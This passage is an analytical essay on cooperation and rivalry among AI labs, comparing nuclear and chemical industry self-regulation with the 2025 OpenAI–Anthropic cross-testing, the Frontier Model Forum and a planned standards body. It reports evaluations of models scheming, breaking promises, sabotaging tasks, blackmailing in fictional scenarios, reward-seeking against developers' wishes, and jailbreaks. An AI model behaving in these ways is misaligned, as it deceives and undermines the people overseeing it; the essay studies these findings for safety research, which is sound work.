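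One example is a scholarly press whose books and journals divisions dislike each other. The books staff think they do the company's core work, while the journals staff think they are its profitable future. A director who told them to forget their divisions would threaten both. The director could instead persuade each division to see itself as distinct but dependent on the other. Doctors and nurses can similarly define themselves by what each contributes to a patient's care, without pretending to do the same job.

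In a joint safety project, engineers from both labs who had a shared identity would say "we are all safety researchers". With a relational identity, lab A's engineers might say "we find dangerous behavior, and lab B works out what causes it". A relational identity builds on the separate roles that Hewstone and Brown recommended, but it also makes the partnership part of what it means to belong to lab A.

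Hogg and colleagues also expect leaders to find a relational identity easier to promote than a merged one. A leader who speaks for a merged group has to seem typical of it, but one side often sees the leader as a member of the other. If lab A's head of safety announced what all responsible labs stand for, lab B's staff might take the statement as lab A's own views. Someone who regularly works with both teams can represent the partnership without claiming to be typical of everyone in it.

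They do not reject shared identities altogether. They expect the relational approach to have the greatest advantage when people identify strongly with their group, feel threatened or in competition, or have unequal status. All three seem likely at AI labs.

Rast, Hogg and van Knippenberg (2018) tested part of the theory in *Intergroup Leadership Across Distinct Subgroups and Identities*. Two studies, with 170 and 120 participants, supported their prediction that leaders do better by promoting a relational identity when people fear losing their group's distinctiveness, and a collective identity when they do not. In a third study, with 136 participants, only the relational approach improved attitudes toward the other group under such a threat.

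These results are promising, but the theory does not aim to reduce favoritism. Hogg and colleagues judge leadership by what the groups produce together, and explicitly not by how their members feel. Two labs could divide a project sensibly, produce an excellent evaluation and still misjudge each other's safety records. A relational identity might also fade once the project ended, because it depends on the partnership.

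### The nuclear operators' institute

The U.S. nuclear power industry is a long-running example of companies building a safety community. In March 1979, a reactor core at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence, and two months later the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The sociologist Joseph Rees studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) and called the result communitarian regulation.

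In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling reported that 26 utilities operated 104 reactors at 66 sites, and that the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspected each site every two years. An inspection team usually had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were peers from other utilities who joined for a single inspection.

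An INPO inspection took five or six weeks, including two weeks at the plant. The team watched people work, tested operators in a simulator and examined training, maintenance and safety culture. INPO sent its report only to the utility's chief executive and the site's managers, but shared useful lessons with the other plants without naming the site.

INPO also graded each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president met privately with the chief executives and revealed every plant's grade. About 40 percent of plants received a 1, and another 40 to 50 percent received a 2. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot. At a larger dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. A former senior nuclear executive compared this recognition to winning an Academy Award.

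Several sanctions backed this peer pressure. The industry's mutual insurance company charged lower premiums for plants with the best grades. It also required its members to belong to INPO or prove they had equivalent oversight, and no utility had ever chosen the second option. If INPO found serious problems, it could notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can shut a plant down.

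These powers worked together at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where inspectors reported pervasive safety problems from December 1984, including employees asleep on the job. INPO sent more inspectors and increasingly critical letters, but the plant's response did not satisfy it, and the NRC then ordered a shutdown. When the utility submitted a plan to reopen, INPO convened a panel of industry experts, which condemned the plan as seriously flawed. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs.

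INPO did not have this authority from the start. According to 2011 slides from CSIS, a research institute in Washington, some members challenged INPO during its first five years. Senior executives responded by reviewing INPO and giving it more power.

The industry's record improved over the following decades, with far fewer emergency shutdowns and less radiation exposure. It is hard to know how much of this INPO caused, because government rules changed and operators gained experience in the same period, and there was no comparable group of American utilities outside INPO. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, cites 1998 research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modeled INPO's effect and attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output to it.

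According to *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022), the nuclear industry resisted government inspections of how managers ran their plants, and in the mid-1980s the NRC deferred to the industry's own efforts under INPO. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when it is funded by the companies it inspects. A safety community can make its members stricter with one another while protecting them all from outside scrutiny. INPO's grades are confidential, so the public can't check whether high grades reflect excellent plants or lenient peers.

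Nobody seems to have measured whether INPO made nuclear staff less biased toward their own utility. But its procedures reduce the harm such bias can do, because nobody grades their own plant. AI labs could copy this principle without first changing how their employees feel about one another, because engineers who still overrated their own lab would not decide whether its model passed.

### Shared identity or shared danger

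The title of Rees's book, *Hostages of Each Other*, refers to the utilities' mutual dependence. After Three Mile Island, every utility knew that an accident at the worst-run plant could turn the public against all of them. In its account of INPO, the NRC also emphasizes that the industry recognized how any one utility's actions affect all the others.

The timing supports this explanation. Officials told Rees that each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself" before the accident. Operators already shared a technology and a profession, but that had not been enough to bring them together. The accident made them see how much they depended on one another.

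A shared identity may still have helped INPO last. Engineers who inspected other plants formed relationships there and brought ideas home. INPO also taught people to think of safety as part of being a responsible operator. And a chief executive who didn't care what the other executives thought would hardly mind getting a poor grade in a private room.

The chemical industry is a useful comparison. An accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of chemical companies in general. Favorable opinion of the industry in the United States fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990. In 1989, the American trade association launched Responsible Care, a program of more than 100 management practices that all of the association's roughly 180 members had to adopt.

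Chemical companies also faced a shared danger and had a common code, and their executives could put pressure on poor performers at meetings. But King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) quotes a board member who described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

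King and Lenox compared members with non-members and concluded that self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, from the Tuck School of Business, reports King's finding that the program neither attracted more responsible companies nor made its members improve. After it began, however, an accident at one company did less damage to other companies' share prices. The program seems to have improved the industry's reputation more than its conduct.

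The oil spill commission viewed Responsible Care more favorably and attributed its success to peer pressure. King and Lenox's evidence deserves more weight because they compared companies inside and outside the program. The chemical and nuclear industries differ in too many ways for comparing them to isolate the effect of sanctions, but the comparison does cast doubt on whether shared danger and a shared code are enough. A safety pledge signed by every AI lab could likewise persuade each lab's staff that their rivals had become safer, even if nothing had changed.

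It is unclear whether INPO can attract the new companies that are designing smaller reactors. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot program for advanced reactors had joined INPO's program for reactor suppliers. An accident at one of these companies could damage the whole industry, just as in 1979. But most of the newcomers have never built a reactor, and a former NRC official told Camacho that they tend to see INPO as more red tape. Mutual dependence therefore brings companies together only if they recognize it and think membership is worthwhile.

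The new companies may still join INPO. INPO said it was already in contact with most of the leading ones, and in July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to join, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

### Why competition makes the model harder to copy

James Ellis, a former head of INPO, asked in a 2015 talk why other industries could not replicate it. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis lists several advantages the utilities had. A single accident had transformed the whole industry. Utilities served separate regions and so competed less, used essentially identical technology, and did not worry about trade secrets.

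AI labs lack most of these advantages. They sell similar products to the same customers around the world and guard their methods closely. A utility in Pennsylvania would not lose customers by helping one in California run its reactors better, whereas a lab that helps a rival test its models might speed up their release.

A simple calculation shows how competition can cancel out a shared interest in safety:

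net benefit of helping = reduction in the chance of a rival's accident × (harm the accident would do to us − business we would gain from it) − sales we lose by helping

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an accident at another company would cost each company in the industry $10 billion through stricter rules and lost trust, and that sharing a safety method would make the accident one percentage point less likely. For a regional utility that neither gains nor loses customers, sharing the method is worth $100 million (0.01 × $10 billion).

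Now suppose that lab A would win $4 billion of business from lab B after an accident, and that sharing the method would cost lab A $100 million in sales. The benefit to lab A of sharing is 0.01 × ($10 billion − $4 billion) = $60 million, so it would lose a net $40 million. Even if its staff felt deeply committed to a common safety community, its managers would still have a financial reason to refuse.

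Favoritism could make that refusal more likely. If lab A's staff think lab B is reckless, they may expect it to use any help to move faster rather than more safely. But favoritism could also make them more willing to help, since they have more reason to prevent an accident if they think lab B is likely to cause one.

Labs would have more reason to share information if it mattered for safety but revealed little about how to build a better product, such as reports of accidents and near misses. Insurance discounts or a requirement to take part could also outweigh the lost sales.

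The oil spill commission considered these problems when it asked whether offshore drilling companies could create their own INPO. It thought they should, but noted that they were more diverse than the utilities, and that they worried about exposing trade secrets and would need assurance that cooperating would not break antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. It also warned against giving the job to the industry's main lobbying group. Industry officials had told the commission that the group's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every company could already meet.

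Any standards body for AI would face the same temptation. It would also need someone outside the industry who could act on a bad result. INPO's inspectors criticized the Peach Bottom nuclear plant for years, but the NRC shut it down. Even in nuclear power, that outside support is under strain. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The importance of an independent nuclear safety regulator* (2026) reports that recent developments have challenged the NRC's independence.

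## Joint evaluations and shared research between AI labs

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. The exercise somewhat resembled INPO's peer inspections of nuclear plants, but INPO's teams worked on site and had a regulator's backing. The AI labs tested each other's models over the internet, and no outside authority was ready to act on a bad result.

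### The 2025 exchange of tests

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The public could already use all six models. OpenAI used the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, which returns a model's answers but does not reveal how the company trained it. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests.

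Each lab used tests it had developed for its own work, with few changes, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. The labs published their results at the same time, on August 27, 2025. *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* (Zeff, 2025) reported that the companies wanted to find blind spots in their internal testing and show how leading labs could work together on safety.

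OpenAI tested how well models keep following a developer's instructions when a user pushes against them and resist jailbreaks, prompts written to get around safety training. It also tested for hallucinations (made-up facts) and for scheming, such as lying or cheating to reach a goal. In one scheming scenario, the model can get access to a restricted tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it. It then faces a task where breaking the promise would produce a much better result. OpenAI ran each of 13 such scenarios 100 times per model.

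Anthropic relied more on long simulated conversations. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of Anthropic's report, automated agents built on Claude held thousands of conversations with the models. Another agent ran 50 open-ended investigations of each model, each about 100 turns long. Anthropic's staff also wrote fictional scenarios that gave a model the chance to blackmail someone, leak documents or deny medical care.

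### How each lab rated its rival

If staff at both labs strongly favored their own models, each lab would probably have ranked them first in most areas and explained away their weak results. The table shows the main comparisons and the labs' explanations.

| Tested by | Area | Result | Explanation or caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Following the developer's instructions | Claude slightly ahead of o3 | The prompts came from attacks on OpenAI's own models |
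| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini ahead of Claude | Errors by the automatic grader caused most of the gap on one of the two tests |
| OpenAI | Factual questions without web search | Claude made fewer errors, o3 gave more correct answers | All the models do very well when they can search |
| OpenAI | Scheming | Almost no difference between the companies | Most scenarios targeted OpenAI's smaller reasoning models |
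| Anthropic | Alignment overall | o3 ahead of Claude Opus 4 in most areas | The set-up may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage |
| Anthropic | Refusing to help with misuse | Claude and o3 well ahead of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini | None noted |
| Anthropic | Secretly sabotaging a task | Claude succeeded more often, which is the worse result | Claude was better at such tasks in general |

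Neither lab ranked its own models first on every measure. Anthropic rated OpenAI's o3 above its own Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI found that Claude did better than o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. Both labs also agreed that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were comparatively easy to misuse.

The best evidence against favoritism comes from OpenAI's main jailbreak test. Its staff put 60 forbidden questions to the models in about 20 variations each, and an automatic grader scored the answers. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's staff could have stopped at these scores, which favored their own models over Anthropic's, but they read a large selection of the failures and concluded that the grader had caused most of the gap. It had often marked polite, indirect refusals as failures, and Claude gave more of these. For example, when a prompt asked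 how a landlord could hide discrimination against tenants, Claude Opus 4 replied with advice on lawful screening, and the grader counted this as a successful jailbreak.

OpenAI's staff were also generous to their own models. In another test, a model had to act as a math tutor and avoid giving away the answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored below the best models, but OpenAI noted that both GPT models accept a separate developer message, which Claude does not, and that GPT-4.1's score rose above 0.75 when the testers used it. OpenAI also mentioned GPT-5, which it had launched earlier that month, at least seven times, usually to say that it had improved on a weakness, but offered no similar reassurance about newer Claude models. This difference may reflect knowledge rather than loyalty, since OpenAI's staff knew far more about their own new model than about anything Anthropic was developing.

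OpenAI accepted Anthropic's criticism, unlike people in the merger experiments described earlier, who tended to dismiss criticism from a partner organization. But OpenAI treated o3's good results as outside confirmation of its approach, and said the weaknesses generally matched problems it was already working on. Neither response suggests that Anthropic's findings changed many minds at OpenAI.

Anthropic's explanation of the sabotage result is more favorable to Claude than the result itself. It may still be correct, because a model must be able to complete a complicated task before it can both complete and sabotage it. After adjusting for general ability, Anthropic found o4-mini relatively effective at sabotage. Anthropic also disclosed that it had relied heavily on Claude to summarize and score the results, which could have biased them in Anthropic's favor even if every researcher was fair.

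### When the ranking depends on values

Two fair-minded teams could rank the same models differently on the hallucination tests. Claude refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions. In one test of short factual questions, OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer, so they gave more correct answers but also more wrong ones. The ratio of correct to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the Claude models.

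Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right and 15 wrong. A bolder model answers 90 and gets 45 right and 45 wrong. A tester could score them with this formula:

score = right answers − w × wrong answers

The weight w is the harm of a wrong answer relative to the benefit of a right one. If w is 0.5, the cautious model scores 7.5 and the bolder one 22.5. If w is 2, they score −15 and −45, so the cautious model ranks higher. The ranking reverses at w = 1, and test results cannot determine what w should be.

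OpenAI's staff said they prefer a refusal to a wrong answer when a model is unsure, which favors Claude. They also said Claude's many refusals made it less useful and recommended that Anthropic give them specific attention. Both views are reasonable, but a team could weigh refusals against wrong answers in whatever way helped its own model, perhaps without noticing, and still publish accurate numbers.

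### What the reports can't show

Both companies could review their reports before publication, and each knew that its own models were the subject of its rival's forthcoming report. Staff therefore had good reason to be polite, whatever they thought in private. For the same reason, the remarks about GPT-5 may reflect OpenAI's marketing more than its researchers' opinions.

The people who ran the tests may also have been fairer to rivals than their colleagues were, and nobody appears to have measured their opinions of the other lab before or after the exercise. The tests covered models rather than companies, so a researcher could admire Claude's results and still believe that Anthropic releases models too quickly.

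Labs could use the same kind of material for a better test of favoritism. Staff at lab A would score answers from both labs' models, sometimes with the model's name visible and sometimes without it:

bias from names = (own model, named − own model, unnamed) − (rival's model, named − rival's model, unnamed)

Suppose staff give both models a 5 out of 7 when they can't see the names, then rate the same answers again with the names shown and give their own model 5.5 and the rival's 4.6. Their own model gained 0.5 points and the rival's lost 0.4, so the bias is 0.9 points. A difference in quality can't explain it.

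Hiding the names might not be enough. In OpenAI's published examples, o3's private reasoning is full of odd phrases such as "illusions overshadow", which anyone who had worked with o3 might recognize. Testers would have to leave out the reasoning or use staff who did not know either model well.

### Attempts to repeat the exercise

Shortly after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its models in a dispute over terms of use. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), both companies said the decision was unrelated to the joint evaluation. Even so, engineers who had just cooperated with a rival saw their managers in a dispute with it. Allport's condition of support from authorities is hard to meet when companies that cooperate in one area are also in conflict elsewhere.

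OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published a second round in 2026, but they came close to arranging one. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* revealed the talks in September. According to a Chinese summary of that story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each would have tested the other's commercial models through an API and promised not to keep the other's data.

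The proposed agreement excluded unreleased models, so each lab would have tested its rival's models only after their release, too late to influence that decision. The tests could still have corrected mistaken opinions, but they would have given staff little reason to see themselves as jointly responsible for what either company released.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies' deal to test each other's models reached the contract stage before they abandoned it for unknown reasons. Ehsan, who was writing for investors, suggests that liability could be an obstacle. If a lab releases a model after a rival has warned it about a dangerous flaw, the warning becomes written proof that the lab knew about the risk. Refusing outside testing avoids creating that record, so a company's lawyers have a reason to refuse even if its safety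 staff trust the rival completely.

Ehsan also points to distillation, the practice of training a cheaper model on a stronger model's answers. A rival allowed to send thousands of test questions would get the answers it needs to do this. The promise not to keep data would have addressed this only if each lab believed the other would honor it. Favoritism could therefore obstruct the contact that might reduce it, because staff who distrust a rival will expect it to copy their work.

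Even a successful agreement might have encouraged leniency. Ehsan warns that two dominant labs certifying each other could make it harder for competitors to enter the market while doing little to make AI safer. In the invented example from the start, such leniency would mean lab A's staff giving both labs a 6 when informed outsiders give both a 5.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reported on September 15 that OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on safety. According to Digi.no's *OpenAI samarbeider med Anthropic og Google om KI-sikkerhet*, OpenAI executive Chris Lehane said that the work had gone on for several weeks and that the companies did not need an antitrust exemption. His remarks show that the companies were cooperating, but not that their engineers were testing each other's models or working together every day.

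### Research written together

In the 2025 exercise, OpenAI's staff could run all their tests on Claude without needing results from Anthropic's staff. Writing a paper together usually requires more coordination, because the researchers have to agree on a method, what the results mean and what to claim.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) was written by eight researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deceptive behavior in AI models. They wanted to know whether training teaches a model to do what its grader rewards, even when its developers want something else. The grader is the automatic process that scores a model's answers during training.

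The researchers took saved copies of o3 from different stages of a training run that did not include safety training. They trained each copy further on invented documents about what the grader rewarded and what OpenAI's leadership wanted. One version learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the leadership preferred honesty, and another learned the reverse. The researchers then gave both versions a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise.

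| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the documents favored finishing the task | Broke the promise when the documents favored honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the table, "favored" refers to what the grader supposedly rewarded. The later version's behavior depended much more on this, and Højmark and colleagues call the result "a clear alignment failure". OpenAI's researchers thus joined in a serious public criticism of how one of their company's models had developed. The paper also discusses similar behavior in Anthropic's models, using Anthropic's own published accounts, and does not present the problem as one that only a careless competitor would have.

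The project required cooperation because outsiders can't normally get unfinished copies of a company's model. OpenAI and Apollo had also worked together before, designing the scheming scenarios for the 2025 exercise and, in another project, training models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI reported that this training reduced the rate of covert actions from 13 to 0.4 percent in o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in o4-mini, though rare but serious failures remained.

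However, Apollo does not compete with OpenAI for customers. Working with Apollo's researchers may make OpenAI's staff more open to outside criticism without changing what they think of Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The soccer and cricket experiments suggest that goodwill toward teammates often does not extend to the rest of the teammates' group, so there is little reason to expect goodwill toward Apollo to extend to a different company.

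Papers co-written by staff of rival labs are more relevant. In its report on the 2025 exercise, OpenAI mentions one by researchers from several labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper suggests that monitoring the reasoning models write out before answering is an effective but fragile way to understand possible scheming.

A paper co-written by employees of competing labs shows that they can agree on a technical claim in public, but not that writing it changed anyone's opinion of a rival. The researchers who chose to collaborate may already have respected each other, and the author list does not reveal whether they worked together every day or mostly commented on drafts.

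Some collaboration is limited to commenting on another organization's work. OpenAI gave Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, an early draft about accidentally grading models' written reasoning during training. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a Redwood researcher thanked OpenAI for discussing the draft in detail and changing it to address Redwood's most important criticisms. This gave outsiders a chance to correct OpenAI's judgment of its own work, but they did not have to share responsibility for the result.

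### Conferences and fellowships

Conferences bring together many more researchers than joint papers do. But most attendees don't need each other's help to finish a task, so conferences offer a chance to make friends more than the kind of cooperation Allport had in mind. Attendees may also spend much of their time with colleagues from their own company.

Fellowships usually involve closer work over a longer period. In programs such as MATS, less experienced researchers do projects under established mentors, some of whom work at AI labs. A fellow can study one company's model under a mentor from another and later take a job at a third. But the mentor has higher status, and fellows often have no employer to favor yet. Fellowships may therefore shape the opinions of future employees more than they change those of current ones.

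There seem to be no public data on how many employees of rival labs meet at safety conferences, or how many papers they write together as a result. Attendance alone would say little about collaboration, since a conference of 500 researchers could lead to 50 new collaborations or none.

### Comparing the forms of contact

The table rates each form of contact on Allport's four conditions. The ratings are rough judgments based on how each arrangement works, and the details of a particular project could change them.

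| Form of contact | Equal status | Common goals | Cooperation | Official support | Duration | People involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange of tests | High | Medium | Low | High | About two months | No published total |
| OpenAI and Apollo's research | Medium | High | High | High | Several projects | Eight authors on the 2026 paper |
| Papers by staff of rival labs | Probably high | High | Medium to high | Medium | Varies | Usually a small share of each lab's staff |
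| Review of a draft | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Days or weeks | Authors and reviewers |
| Conferences | Medium to high | Low | Low | Medium | Days | Many, from many organizations |
| Fellowships | Low | High | High | Medium | Months | Mostly early-career researchers |

The exchange of tests gets a high rating for equal status because each lab tested the other under similar terms. It gets a medium rating for common goals because, although both labs wanted to find safety problems, each also had a commercial interest in looking better than the other. OpenAI and Apollo are less equal in status because OpenAI owns the models and can decide what Apollo sees. Reviewers of a draft have even less control because the authors choose which criticisms to accept.

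OpenAI's testers spent much of the two months testing Claude rather than interacting with the people who built it, so that time isn't directly comparable to the seven and a half hours that players in Lowe's cricket leagues spent with men from other castes. Testing a rival's model can correct false beliefs about it, which may be enough to make judgments fairer, but it gives people far fewer chances to become friends or start to feel like one team.

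The exchange also resembled the two-groups condition in the winter survival experiment, where the trios compared answers without having to agree on one and continued to favor their own members. In Ghosh's factory experiment, mixed teams tended to improve attitudes only where the work required constant coordination. By analogy, joint papers should build a shared identity better than swapped test results do, although they reach fewer people and no one has tested this at AI labs.

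A future exchange could combine the two approaches. OpenAI said that more standardized testing tools would make the exercise easier to repeat. If engineers from both labs designed those tools together, they would have to cooperate and agree on what counts as a failure before either side knew whose model had failed.

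## Industry safety bodies and who is left outside them

OpenAI and Anthropic planned a second exchange of tests, but the plan collapsed while they were still negotiating its terms. An industry body could make such cooperation easier by giving companies a permanent arrangement for working together. But employees of member companies may come to see non-member companies as the new outsiders.

### How the Frontier Model Forum works

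The main existing body is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit launched in July 2023 by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined later, making six member firms as of June 2026. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), the Forum's executive director, told Congress that the Forum has industry support, a policy against lobbying, and more than $10 million committed to AI security research and evaluations.

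The Forum has three mandates: to help companies, governments and others share information about AI risks, to develop good practices for the industry, and to support the science of AI safety. Information sharing took longest to arrange because competitors needed legal protection before they could exchange sensitive information. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement, signed by all the member firms in March 2025, that covers three kinds of information.

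| Kind of information | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that weaken a model's safety or security | Jailbreaks, tampering with training data |
| Threats | Attempts to break into a model or manipulate it | Likely attackers, their methods, signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, models acting autonomously |

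Before the agreement, the Forum had tried a simpler arrangement. When Anthropic was publishing several jailbreaks, the Forum helped notify researchers doing similar work at other companies. It did the same with OpenAI's reports on people misusing its models.

Information of this kind could correct some mistaken beliefs about a rival. If lab B warns lab A about a jailbreak, lab A's security staff learn that lab B looks for such problems and is willing to share what it finds. But none of the three categories covers how a lab decides whether a model is ready for release, which staff would need to know to judge whether a rival is reckless.

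In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced that members had shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, questions that could help either a legitimate researcher or someone planning an attack. The update is good evidence that competitors use the channel, but the Forum did not publish how many warnings members had exchanged or what they had changed in response, so there is only weak evidence of how much safer the channel has made them.

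### Who meets whom

The Forum spent about a year working out the agreement's scope with member firms' technical experts and lawyers. Researchers received the early warnings about jailbreaks. There is no public list of current participants, but the work seems to involve a few specialists, with lawyers and policy staff setting the terms.

The effect on a whole company would then be tiny. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 25 of lab A's 5,000 employees deal with lab B through the Forum and raise their rating of lab B by half a point. Another 500 hear about this work and raise theirs by 0.05 points. The change in the company's average rating is:

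(25 × 0.5 + 500 × 0.05) ÷ 5,000 = 0.0075 points

No realistic survey could detect that on a seven-point scale. Two-thirds of the change comes from people who only heard about the contact, and confidentiality makes this indirect effect harder to achieve. The Forum has good reason to keep jailbreaks secret, since publishing them could help attackers. But a company could still tell its staff that a rival had sent a useful warning without revealing the details.

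The average may also be the wrong measure. If one of the 25 decides how lab A responds to outside warnings, making that person's view of lab B fairer could matter more than slightly changing the views of thousands of others. That person could also do more damage than others by becoming too trusting, as the weaker groups did after friendly discussions in laboratory research.

People from several companies are more likely to feel like one team when they write guidance on dual-use prompts, or a joint paper, than when they pass on a warning. Writing the guidance requires them to agree on what a model should answer, while passing on a warning may take only one message.

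### The planned standards authority

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more powerful organization that would test the most capable AI systems before their public release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that he modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for American brokers. He expected the industry to provide most of the money because the organization would need expensive computing power and highly skilled staff.

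The essay set off discussions between Google, OpenAI and Anthropic about creating a standards body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that by September 24 the companies had provisionally named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027.

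*谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of that story by 李, lists four main tasks for SAFA. It would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, define how labs should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and accredit independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. Some members thought the Commerce Department center already doing such tests might not have enough resources.

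Common rules for reporting incidents could make employees' judgments fairer even if their loyalties stayed the same. At present, lab A might disclose every near miss while lab B discloses only incidents that harm someone, making the more open lab look worse. The rules would also give staff an agreed standard before they compared records, a remedy drawn from the theory of ingroup projection.

But if only three labs write the standard, they may base it on their own habits. All three keep their most capable models closed, so customers can use them but not download them. The labs could easily come to treat closed access as basic to responsible behavior, and Meta or a developer of open models would then seem deficient by definition.

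A leader from outside the labs might limit this problem. According to 李, the working group's ideas for senior posts included Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so OpenAI's rivals might doubt Christiano's neutrality.

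### The stalled government role

The three labs first wanted a body with federal oversight, as FINRA has from the Securities and Exchange Commission. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private body for AI, but the order stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, while Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the order lacked enough support inside the administration. The White House then told the three labs to agree on standards within the industry before the government became more involved.

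On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a different agreement. Its voluntary steps include stronger internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Zuckerberg, who had reportedly advised Trump against the standards body, helped inspire this agreement, according to *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026).

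The three arrangements include different companies.

| Company | Frontier Model Forum, June 2026 | SAFA plan, September 2026 | White House accord, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Members | Founders | Signed |
| Meta | Member | Not expected in the first round of evaluations | Signed |
| Amazon and Microsoft | Members | No reported role | Did not sign |
| Nvidia and SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Not members | No reported role | Signed |
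| Cohere and DeepSeek | Not members | No reported role | Did not sign |

The three labs do not appear to have announced SAFA's launch by early December, though their target date had not passed. The six signers of the White House accord had already agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team to monitor model safety by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

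The companies will therefore probably choose their first auditors before SAFA can accredit any. Without a common standard, one company's auditor might check only whether the company followed its own rules, while another's might test whether its company's rules were adequate. Employees who compared the two audits could easily mistake the less demanding audit for a better safety record.

PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety center had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe three proposals in Congress that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Any of these would give an industry body the outside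 authority it now lacks, one that could act on a bad result, as the nuclear regulator did for the nuclear operators' institute. But Congress has not passed any of them, and most measures in the strictest one would take effect only after 18 months.

### Whether the companies need an antitrust exemption

Antitrust law could become a problem if an agreement between the labs raised prices or kept other companies out of a market. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, saw no need for an exemption and, according to Claims Journal, cited the airline industry as a precedent for companies helping each other with safety.

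That argument is strongest for technical warnings. A lab that tells its competitors about a new jailbreak helps them protect their users and does little to reduce competition. An agreement to delay new models would be harder to defend, because it would directly limit what customers could buy. Accrediting auditors falls in between, since excluded companies could argue that the requirements served the founders' commercial interests.

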